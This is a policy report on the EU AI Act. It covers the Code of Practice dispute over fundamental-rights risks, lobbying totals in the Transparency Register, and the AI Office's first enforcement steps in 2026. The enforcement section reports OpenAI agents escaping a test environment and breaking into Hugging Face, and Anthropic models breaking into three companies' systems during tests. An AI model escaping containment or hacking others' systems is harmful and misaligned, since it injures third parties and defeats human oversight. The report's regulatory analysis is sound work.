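On 25 March, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the Greens. The eighth was Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments during Spain's presidency of the EU Council. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) wrote that lawmakers had never intended assessment of these risks to be voluntary, and called the reinterpretation "dangerous, undemocratic". In their view, the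 Code confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks providers must assess. Advanced capabilities help to decide which models are covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk, including risks to rights.

The letter is important evidence of what the negotiators meant, but it quotes the part of the definition that lists fundamental rights without addressing the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who signed it, made the political point more bluntly on social media: "Fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary" (Dutch News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025)).

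A few days later, about sixteen organisations and individuals sent Virkkunen their own letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). The signatories included Article 19, CDT Europe, the children's-rights group 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Two safety organisations, Pour Demain and The Future Society, also signed.

The signatories argued that the change would also damage other parts of the Code. Outside evaluators had to examine only the risks a provider had selected, so a provider that ignored discrimination would avoid an independent test for it. The signatories also objected to building on safety frameworks that companies already used, as the drafters wanted to do. They said that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited seriously tried to deal with human rights and child sexual abuse material. They feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to weaken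 the Code so that more companies would sign. They asked the Commission to add risks to the mandatory list and did not ask it to remove any, so a safety organisation could sign the letter without giving up anything it wanted.

Other groups objected separately. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) protested against the "optional" status of fundamental rights and weaker transparency rules. BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) covers the same two subjects.

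Rights and safety groups also had similar complaints about access, which gave them good reason to work together on the issue. Van der Geest, Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute spoke to the investigators from Corporate Europe Observatory. So did someone from a non-profit working on AI governance, who said civil-society groups had "felt drowned out".

### Leaving or staying

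Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process on 2 April 2025. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the proven dangers AI poses to reliable information. He added that his organisation would not play the useful idiot (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

Reporters Without Borders gave up little access by leaving when it did. Written comments on the third draft had closed on 30 March, and the chairs were about to finish the text in private. If the group had left in October, before anybody had seen a draft, it would have missed three rounds of comments. Its departure also deprived the Commission of a well-known name to cite as evidence of broad participation.

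The groups that stayed thought they could still improve the wording. BEUC thanked the chairs for their "openness and constructive approach" and for a workshop with civil society on 24 March, but accepted that there was little room for large changes. Staying makes more sense for a group that wants to amend a particular clause than for one that thinks the Code ignores the issue it works on.

The two tactics may also have helped each other, because officials who have just seen one organisation walk out have a reason to listen to the next. Brando Benifei, the first signatory of the negotiators' letter, told Meyer that he and other negotiators had met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent it, and that he saw "space for improvement". The text improved, but the letters, the meeting and the walk-out all happened within about ten days, so nobody can say confidently which mattered most.

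### What the final text says

The final Code restored some of what rights groups had lost. A provider starts by listing the risks its model might pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that this list must be based on five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code gives examples that providers "will draw upon", including discrimination, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and risks to privacy and free expression. The provider then decides which of these risks are systemic.

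The Code automatically treats only four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, it still treats being specific to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model's discrimination is not systemic and assess it no further. The AI Office can challenge that conclusion if it has staff who know enough about discrimination.

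Some smaller changes also brought rights into the Code's technical language. The second draft listed "misalignment with human intent and values" among the sources of risk, and the final text gives "disregard for fundamental rights" as an example of misalignment with human values. The second draft mentioned only a model's tendency to "hallucinate", while the final text mentions a tendency to produce misinformation or obscure its sources, which is close to Reporters Without Borders' concern.

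Reactions to the Code were cautiously favourable. Benifei and Michael McNamara welcomed it as a compromise that gave a "first level of protection", but worried about how it would be implemented (Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*). WITNESS, a human-rights group, called it a significant step towards building fundamental rights into AI governance, but criticised the closed-door talks with industry (*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*).

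### Whether safety groups gained

On paper, safety organisations gained nothing when discrimination was removed from the mandatory risks, because the risks they care about most were already mandatory in the second draft. The Future Society and Pour Demain publicly opposed the change, both on principle and for the practical reason that letting providers choose which risks outside evaluators examined would set a bad precedent for every risk on the list.

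The Future of Life Institute did not sign the joint letter. This is weak evidence that it approved of the change, because EDRi, Access Now and BEUC, which clearly care about discrimination, did not sign either. Uuk told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission's attempt to be business-friendly was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech", but he was talking about the general direction of policy.

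Most of the nine experts who wrote the Code's systemic-risk rules came from the safety field or close to it, and their draft treated discrimination as an optional risk. They still held to the narrow reading in July. In the statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, the nine asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the rules for about five to 15 providers and worried that hundreds of models would soon pass the compute threshold.

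The distraction charge is partly right about this episode. The safety field's main concerns stayed in every draft, a central concern of the rights groups did not, and Google and Microsoft got a change they had lobbied for. But the safety organisations known to have taken a public position opposed that change. The drafters may have acted out of legal caution or to secure signatures, and neither motive requires believing that extinction matters more than discrimination.

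### Separate donors

The two camps also get much of their money from different places. A common source for digital-rights work is the European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations for civil-society organisations working on AI in Europe. Safety organisations depend more on people who made fortunes in technology and on donors linked to effective altruism. NEWS.am names Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as backers of the Future of Life Institute, and says the Institute's ties to effective altruism had raised eyebrows in Brussels.

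A rights group that campaigns against the power of technology billionaires has an obvious reason to distrust an organisation they finance. Musk is an especially awkward donor because his company xAI is now one of the providers that the Office supervises. But a donor's identity is a poor guide to a group's position on any one clause. The Future Society relies on a few large donors, yet it signed the letter on discrimination. The American developers that the safety groups' donors helped to make famous lobbied against much of what those groups wanted.

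The more lasting effect of separate funding may be that the two kinds of groups meet less often. Groups with different donors tend to have separate conferences, fellowships and grant deadlines, so they have fewer chances to draft a letter together. The Talos Fellowship is an exception, since it has placed fellows at the Center for Democracy and Technology.

### The Digital Omnibus and the incidents of 2026

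The Digital Omnibus postponed high-risk rules that matter greatly to digital-rights organisations, but it didn't change the date that mattered most to safety organisations, the one for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. EDRi and Access Now campaigned against the Commission's plan, whereas a safety organisation could have accepted the delay with little harm to its own agenda. But the Omnibus also bans AI that generates non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which rights groups had failed to make mandatory risks in the Code.

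The incidents of 2026 weakened one of the arguments that had divided the camps, that loss of control was a purely theoretical risk. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which had asked sixteen months earlier for more attention to immediate concerns. Rights groups also have their own reasons to care about an agent that breaks into other people's systems, since those systems may hold personal data.

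There are some signs of closer contact. Lázaro Cabrera, who had argued against the third draft, now co-chairs the Advisory Forum. In November 2026, Nicolas Moës of The Future Society helped brief the Forum on working with the Scientific Panel. But CDT Europe and The Future Society had signed the same letter twenty months earlier, so this cooperation started well before the incidents.

The incidents may also have increased competition for the AI Office's time. Safety organisations would have lost nothing if the Code had included a longer list of mandatory risks, but the AI Safety unit is small, and staff who read OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about breaches of containment will have less time to check whether a provider was right to decide that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk.

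## Industry and safety lobbying in the Transparency Register

The technology industry has far more lobbyists in Brussels than the safety organisations. In 2025 its companies and trade associations declared the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in the Transparency Register. Three of the best-known safety organisations declare 6.35 between them, or about one for every 140 industry lobbyists. The comparison is rough, because the industry's lobbyists work on every digital law and the register does not cover some of the ways both sides reach officials, and it is a poor predictor of which side wins.

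### What lobbyists have to declare

The Commission, the Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, run the register together. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, reported that the register contained 17,269 organisations in April 2026. Of these, 47% were companies or business associations and 27% were NGOs.

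The EU institutions call the register mandatory, while *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), published by the German group LobbyControl with Corporate Europe Observatory, calls it voluntary. Both are partly right, because no law obliges a company to register and nobody can fine it for a false entry, but an unregistered company cannot get a meeting with a senior Commission official.

| Information | Form | Who supplies it |
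|---|---|---|
| Spending on EU lobbying | A band, such as €100,000 to €199,999 | Commercial organisations |
| Total budget and main donors | Exact sums | Non-commercial organisations |
| Lobbyists | People, and the share of their time they spend on EU affairs | All organisations |
| Parliament passes | Number of people with a badge | Parliament |
| Commission meetings | Date, official and subject | Commission |

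The shares of working time add up to full-time equivalents (FTE). The Future Society, for example, declared one person at 75%, two at 50% and one at 25%, which makes 2 FTE.

Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) warns journalists that only the register's data on passes and meetings come from the EU institutions. Organisations report everything else about themselves, and some of it cannot be true. The European Biogas Association, for example, declared 12 full-time lobbyists and a budget of less than €100,000, but also reported paying €156,000 to outside consultants.

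In 2025, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained about suspicious entries in the register. Most of the money involved turned out to be overstated, although the two groups worry most about companies that declare too little. The complaint led to changes worth €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million was spending that companies had left out. The rest consisted of downward corrections and entries that disappeared from the register. These changes show that an industry total can be too high or too low, but not that the register overstates lobbying as a whole, because large exaggerations are easier to notice than omissions.

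The two groups run LobbyFacts, a website that copies the register every day and keeps old entries that the official site does not. Most of the published industry totals come from LobbyFacts.

### Why the budgets cannot be compared

Companies declare what they spend on lobbying, but since September 2021 non-commercial organisations have declared their whole budget, including spending on work unrelated to the EU. Transparency International EU, which displays the register's data on Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists* page, warns that comparing the two kinds of budget is "factually misleading".

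The Future Society's total budget for 2023 was €1.99 million, while Meta declares at least €10 million for EU lobbying alone. The five-to-one ratio between these figures understates the gap in EU lobbying spending, because The Future Society's budget covers all its work worldwide.

An organisation can volunteer a figure for its lobbying spending in the additional information section of its register entry. The Future of Life Institute did so for 2024, which makes it one of the few safety organisations whose spending anyone can compare with a company's.

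### Whose meetings the Commission publishes

Until the end of 2024, only commissioners, their personal advisers and the directors-general who head departments had to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The rule covered about 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency* (2024). The Good Lobby, which campaigns for fairer lobbying, and three other groups had asked for a wider rule in July 2024. Since 1 January 2025, the rule has covered about 1,500 officials, down to heads of unit.

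*Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* allows managers below commissioners to meet lobbyists only if they are registered. Within two weeks of a meeting, the managers must publish its date, place and subject, along with minutes of the main points and any conclusions. At the AI Office, these rules apply to the director, Lucilla Sioli, and to Matthieu Delescluse as head of the AI Safety unit. They do not apply to the unit's technical specialists, who may know more about a provider's model than either manager.

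The decision also exempts from publication meetings about work under a Commission contract, meetings in which someone responds to a direct request for information or expertise, and meetings that form part of an administrative procedure. The data therefore leave out some of the closest contacts with both industry and safety groups. For example, meetings where SaferAI and GovAI discuss their work under the safety tender need not be published, nor do meetings where a provider answers a formal request for information.

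The wider rule has made the recent figures much larger. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access?*, counted 5,813 meetings in roughly the first four months of the current Commission, compared with 2,183 over a similar period of the previous one. He counts a meeting once for each organisation present, so one meeting with three companies adds three to the total. Most of the increase probably reflects better reporting.

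By the end of April 2026 the number had reached 27,523. Only 16% involved NGOs, and 500 organisations accounted for 47%.

### What the technology industry declares

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the technology industry's entries three times. *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) gives the results for the first two years. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025) gives the fullest account of the third study.

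| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared annual spending | €97 million | €113 million | €151 million |
| Ten biggest spenders | | €40 million | €49 million |
| Companies and associations | | 565 or 651 | 733 |
| Lobbyists (FTE) | | 699 | 890 |
| People with Parliament passes | | | 437 |

The researchers select the companies and associations that lobby on digital policy and add up the lower ends of their spending bands. In 2023 they instead used the midpoint for the lowest band, below €10,000. The true total should therefore be higher than the published one, if the organisations report their spending honestly.

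In 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory reported 651 organisations, but Marinescu's account of the later study gives 565 for that year. The researchers may have changed which organisations they included. The number of organisations grew by 13% over the next two years based on the first figure, or by 30% based on the second.

The rise in reported spending may also overstate the growth in lobbying. The total rose by €38 million between 2023 and 2025, but the ten biggest spenders account for only €9 million of that. Much of the rest may have come from organisations that were new to the register, and some of those had surely been lobbying already. Across all sectors, 4,112 organisations registered in 2025, which Kergueno attributes largely to the new rules on meetings. Others were new to Brussels. Stieffatre (2025), in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, mentions OpenAI,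 Anthropic and Mistral AI as recent arrivals. The 22% rise among the ten biggest spenders is a safer estimate of how much lobbying grew than the 34% rise in the total.

Most of the 733 organisations lobby on a small scale. On average they declare 1.2 full-time equivalent staff and about €206,000 in lobbying spending a year, so the Future of Life Institute has more people working on EU policy than a typical industry organisation. The industry's strength comes from the number of organisations and from a few very large spenders. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* ranks Meta first with €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple with €7 million each. The top ten also includes Telefónica, Intel and Samsung, whose main business is not training frontier models.

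The third study also counted meetings, but only for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The five had 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, or 1.17 per working day. Their individual totals add up to 170, presumably because some meetings included more than one of them. AI came up in 58 of the 146 meetings (40%), compared with 23 for data centres and cloud services. The companies also had 232 meetings with members of the European Parliament. The figure of three meetings a day in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) includes both institutions.

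### Why the 2026 total is only €73 million

In June 2026 LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory put the figure for technology at €73 million. This was lower because the study, which compared all sectors, included only organisations that declare at least €1 million a year, not because the industry had halved its spending. Only 23 technology companies and associations met that condition.

The biggest technology companies were spending more than before. Amazon's spending had risen to €9 million and Apple's to €8 million, while Meta stayed in the top band, which begins at €10 million. Together, the 23 organisations declared 58% more than they had in 2020. They also spent more than their counterparts in finance (€66.75 million), energy (€52 million) and chemicals (€46.5 million).

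Comparing the two studies suggests that around 3% of the industry's registered organisations pay for about half of its declared lobbying. The exact share is uncertain because the entries are some seven months apart.

### What safety organisations declare

| Organisation | Financial year | Lobbyists (FTE) | Parliament passes | Commission meetings | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2024 | 3.25 (six people) | 0 | Unclear | €446,619 on EU advocacy |
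| The Future Society | 2023 | 2 (four people) | 0 | 6 | €1,990,992 in total |
| GovAI | Unclear | 1.1 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The Future Society's figures are from its September 2024 entry on LobbyFacts. The entry lists seven meetings but counts one twice, a conversation with an adviser on 24 August 2022 that appears under both of his commissioner's portfolios. The six meetings took place over about two years, all under the narrower rule. The Future Society may also have met heads of unit in that time, but the Commission would not have published those meetings.

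The Institute's figures come from Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*, which checked them against the Institute's own statement. The €446,619 covers staff salaries and payments to Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy. The wiki previously listed 2.5 FTE, but the text it checked gives 3.25. GovAI's 1.1 FTE also comes from a copy of its entry, so both figures are a little less certain than The Future Society's.

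The Centre for Future Generations is omitted because its staff numbers do not measure lobbying. Companyweb's *Information about CFG*, which draws on Belgian company accounts, lists 10.9 FTE for 2024, far fewer than the almost 40 experts and fellows the organisation mentioned. Fellows and contractors may not count as employees, and an annual average would hide rapid growth. Many of these people also worked on biotechnology or climate, and neither figure shows how much time they spent on the EU institutions.

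### Working out the ratios

The three organisations have 3.25, 2 and 1.1 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff, a total of 6.35. The industry's 890 is about 140 times that. If the wiki's older figure for the Institute were right, the total would be 5.6 FTE and the industry's figure would be about 159 times as large.

Spending can be compared directly only between the Institute and individual companies. Meta's spending band starts at €10 million and has no upper limit, so its spending is at least 22 times the Institute's €446,619.

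If The Future Society and GovAI spend as much per full-time lobbyist as the Institute does, about €137,000, the three would together spend about €870,000 a year. The whole industry's €151 million would be about 170 times as much. This is close enough to the staff ratio to suggest that neither ratio is badly wrong. The industry spends about €170,000 per lobbyist, which is not very different from the Institute's figure.

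### What the ratios leave out

The largest distortion is that industry lobbyists work on all of digital law, from telecoms to consumer protection, while the three safety organisations work almost entirely on AI. One way to correct for this is to assume that AI takes up the same share of the industry's lobbying time as it does of the big companies' Commission meetings. If that share were 40%, the industry would have 356 FTE working on AI, and the ratio would fall to 1 to 56. That figure would still include people working on subjects like AI in medical devices, which safety organisations rarely work on.

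The count of safety lobbyists is also incomplete. Counting all eight people whom the Centre for Future Generations once listed on its AI team as full-time Brussels lobbyists would bring the ratio down to about 1 to 25. That would overstate the Centre's lobbying but still omit Pour Demain, SaferAI and others. For AI policy, a ratio between 1 to 25 and 1 to 60 is probably more accurate than 1 to 140, though the entries also come from different years.

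Other omissions make the industry look smaller than it is. The count of 890 lobbyists excludes those at consultancies, which work for many clients. Fleishman-Hillard, one of the larger firms, had 45 full-time-equivalent staff and 57 Parliament passes in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *Fleishman-Hillard*. That is seven times the staff of the three safety organisations. Leaving out consultancies affects the headcount more than the spending, because a client's declared budget should already include their fees. LobbyControl excluded them from its 2026 totals to avoid counting the same money twice.

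Think tanks can also promote an industry's arguments. Marinescu reports that the five biggest technology companies all fund Bruegel, the Centre for European Reform, the Centre for European Policy Studies and CERRE. Funding doesn't prove that a company chose a think tank's conclusions, and the same is true for the safety organisations that depend on a few donors. The industry total excludes think tank staff because it covers only companies and trade associations.

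The Transparency Register by design does not cover pressure from the US government. The Commission's decision on meetings exempts foreign governments and their embassies, and the register does not measure the influence of a tariff threat. LobbyControl describes how companies have used US government pressure. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said the company would ask President Trump for help whenever it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. A week later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged American senators to push back against EU digital laws. A think tank in Brussels could not exert comparable pressure, however many lobbyists it had.

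Parliament passes are a limited measure of access because organisations can meet members without them. Amazon lost its passes in February 2024 after refusing to attend a hearing on working conditions in its warehouses, but it still had 49 meetings with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, more than any of the five companies except Meta. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society had no passes, but this did not necessarily prevent them from meeting members.

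### One win and one loss for the smaller side

Access is also different from influence, as Kergueno stresses about his own figures. The Future of Life Institute, for example, had two people on its EU team in January 2022, when the industry was declaring about €97 million a year. The Bundestag lobby register's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) records that the Institute wanted the AI Act to regulate general-purpose models. (The German parliament asks lobbyists what they want from a law, whereas the Future Society's EU entry lists only the laws it works on.) Lawmakers regulated those models, and NEWS.am, relaying Politico, reported that most people thought the Institute had been effective in Brussels.

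Comparing the totals makes the Institute look more outnumbered on this question than it was, partly because it treats the industry as one opponent. The Institute wanted to move duties from the companies that use general-purpose models to the few that develop them, which suited many of the European businesses included in the industry figures. It also had allies in Parliament and among other civil-society groups, and ChatGPT then made the subject impossible to ignore.

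The Institute partly won a second, narrower argument, for compulsory testing by qualified, independent third parties. The Bundestag lobby register's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) listed this as the Institute's aim ten days before the Code of Practice appeared, and the final Code required such testing with two exceptions.

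The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules, by contrast, favoured industry. Digital-rights organisations had more at stake in these rules than safety organisations did, but they too were far smaller than the industry. In October 2025, according to Kroet, the Commission still said that it was not considering a pause in the AI Act. The following month it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which later postponed the high-risk rules.

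Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the proposal closely matched what large technology companies had asked for. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* relays this claim. The two groups have good evidence of unequal access. The Commission held five "reality check" workshops while preparing the package, and 114 of the 138 participants came from companies, compared with nine from civil society.

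However, a match between companies' demands and the results does not show that lobbying caused those results. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had singled out the AI Act for deregulation in September 2024, and the Commission's president had made "simplification" a priority. The US government was also pressing for weaker digital rules. Companies may have got what they asked for because the Commission already wanted to do much of it.

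The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had called for the whole AI Act to be suspended. The industry lobby won a delay for one part of the Act, but the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models did not change, although the lobby had the same money and American support in both cases. Meta complained in a paper for Ireland's presidency of the Council that the Omnibus "falls significantly short".

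The difference in size probably matters most when a law covers many subjects. A small organisation can prepare one argument very well and take it to the few people drafting an article, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2022. But it cannot send someone to every workshop on a package that amends several laws, or answer every industry paper about the package, the way a company with dozens of lobbyists and three trade associations can.

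## What enforcement has delivered so far

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent two rounds of formal questions to AI companies. By early December 2026 there was no public report of a compulsory evaluation, a formal proceeding or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models. Two episodes that year challenged the system. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the AI Act may not cover.

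### The requests of August 2026

The best-supported date for the first information requests is 24 August, three weeks after the enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives that date, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. An article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

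Mondaq describes two sets of questions:

| | Safety and security | Transparency and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Developers of some of the most advanced models | Companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the Office's informal talks |
| Subjects | Protecting models, independent outside evaluation, monitoring models after release | How the company complies with EU copyright law, and a detailed summary of its training data |

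Mondaq says the copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, while Borak gives the same figure for all recipients, which are in the United States, Europe and Asia. If Mondaq is right, the total is slightly higher. Some of the companies without a summary may not need one yet, because older models have a grace period until August 2027.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The major Chinese developers have not signed the Code of Practice, so the Office cannot assume that they follow it.

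Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For requests about models, Mondaq says the Commission can also fine a company for not answering, and dpa-AFX likewise calls the requests binding. All the companies replied, so nobody has had to test this. Virkkunen said on 9 November that the Office was still analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

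Virkkunen also told the Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges companies to have outside experts test very capable models. That overstates the law, because the requirement comes from the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so the Office can reasonably ask them which outside experts tested their models and, if none did, which of the Code's two exceptions they relied on.

### More questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

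Reports in mid-October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have used "investigation" loosely. Several news sites carried the story, following Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The German technology site Hardwareluxx wrote in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient, but the subjects it lists are the same as those of the August questions: security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. In November, Virkkunen was still describing investigations as a possible later step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

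The Office sent its specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. It asked which models were responsible, what effects the incidents had in Europe, and what corrections were made afterwards. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She said that other companies had also had incidents, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

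Her last point is the most troubling for a regulator, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The duty to report therefore depends on how well each company monitors its models, which may be why the Office asked about monitoring in both rounds.

The Office has also opened ways to receive information that do not depend on the provider. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on someone else's model. Those businesses have a legal right to complain, and according to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds for a formal request. But whistleblowers are likely to be more useful for revealing failures during testing, because customers never see the tests.

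The Commission sent another set of requests on 2 December, the day the ban on "nudification" apps took effect. They went to Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, so the requests are not an example of enforcement against model providers.

### The wait for Mythos

In May 2026, three months before its new powers began, the Commission had to ask for access to models that were unusually good at hacking, such as Mythos. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to its technology, and that talks with Anthropic were good but it was too early to predict their outcome, the American radio station KFGO reported. The Commission had not decided who would use any access it received. Regnier named the cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office and DG CNECT as candidates,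 The Decoder reported.

Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing about its Mythos model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to the model. Even so, the EU needed months to test it "following US export control orders", AFP reported in October (via The New Indian Express). An EU official told AFP anonymously that the same thing could happen again.

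The new powers solve only part of this problem. The Commission can now require a reluctant company to provide access to a model under Article 92, and can fine the company for refusing. But if the American government forbids the company to share the model, a European fine cannot make sharing it legal. The Commission would then have to either negotiate with Washington or keep the model off the European market until the Commission could test it.

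Which body gets access also matters. ENISA is a sensible choice for a model whose main danger is hacking, but it does not assess loss of control or biological risks. To assess those, the AI Office would need access itself, early enough to act before the model's release.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission before they told the public, according to a wire report on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator. A Commission official said at the time that the Commission might follow up "more formally".

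The legal difficulty is that the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to providers "placing such models on the market", in the European Commission's words, which means first making them available in the EU. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before that point. Hardwareluxx notes that this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers were thinking of planned trials, and OpenAI had not planned to test its agents on Hugging Face.

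Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* argues that internal models and tests before release are generally outside the Act, so it may not cover incidents in a test environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers also contest the Act's reach. Brando Benifei and three other MEPs also say that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected.

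The Commission rejects this. Regnier told AFP that it can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Another official was more cautious, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during a test, but that they start to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Both officials tie enforcement to a model's escape, so neither statement supports the broader claim in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

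The Commission has some good arguments:

- **Some duties start early.** Providers must assess systemic risks that arise during development, and they must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. Lawmakers evidently did not want the Act to ignore everything before release.
- **At least one of the models may already have been on sale.** Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was available in the EU, OpenAI already had duties for it, and a test of a released model is not a test before release.
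- **The Commission treats related versions as one model.** An unreleased version could therefore fall under the Act because an earlier one from the same pre-training run is on the market.

The Commission's argument is much weaker for an entirely new model. The exemption depends on whether the provider has put the model on the market, and a break-in doesn't count because nobody has offered the model to a customer. A court might accept that the harm brought the model within the Act, but it would have to read the law generously. In November the Commission asked which models were involved and where the EU was affected, and its case would depend on those two facts.

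Benifei and his colleagues would have a point even if the Commission's reading prevailed. Under that reading, the Commission can act after a model has escaped and done damage in the EU, but it cannot inspect a weak test environment beforehand, so preventing the next escape would still depend mostly on the company.

The four members complained after the EU shelved a separate law on AI liability. Such a law could have made it easier for victims to claim compensation, whereas a fine under the AI Act only punishes the provider. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, shares their concern. He told AFP that "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible if a provider sells a model that then hacks a website. He was less worried about the market rules, since the Act requires developers to deal with safety risks before they release a model.

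### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers over model providers began. Negotiations had broken down in the spring over how to treat AI in machinery and medical devices, but Parliament and the member states later reached a deal.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities, according to Legal 500's account of the law's recitals. They set fixed new dates, so a further delay in the standards would not automatically delay the rules. They also gave providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months, until 2 December, to mark the systems' output in a form that software can detect.

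The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, and The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says the Act's core requirements are unchanged.

The Office's powers over AI systems, the products built on models, did change. Under the amended Act, as Mondaq describes it, the Office supervises two kinds of system, while national authorities supervise the rest:

- systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model;
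- systems built into very large online platforms or search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act.

The AI Office would supervise ChatGPT, for example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. A national authority would normally supervise a recruitment tool that another company builds on an OpenAI model. The Office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people when it investigates a system it supervises, but its main tools for investigating models are still document requests and evaluations. It could therefore have stronger means of investigating a chatbot than of investigating the more dangerous model behind it.

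The Commission has drafted a procedural regulation for cases about AI systems. Safety organisations are following it, and the Future of Life Institute has responded with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

The Commission's responsibilities also overlap on ChatGPT, which it has designated as a very large search engine. This means the staff who enforce the Digital Services Act supervise ChatGPT as well. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface wants those staff and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments, according to Uuk. Otherwise, OpenAI could have to explain the same risk to two teams in the same department.

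### Criticism of the pace and the resources

Axel Voss, a member of Ursula von der Leyen's party family, told Politico that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He thought the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. Benifei credits the Act with anticipating that agents might go rogue, but he wants the Office to have more technical staff, political backing and operational independence. Pandit also thinks it needs far more people. The New York Times reached a similar conclusion after more than 20 interviews, and added that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act down.

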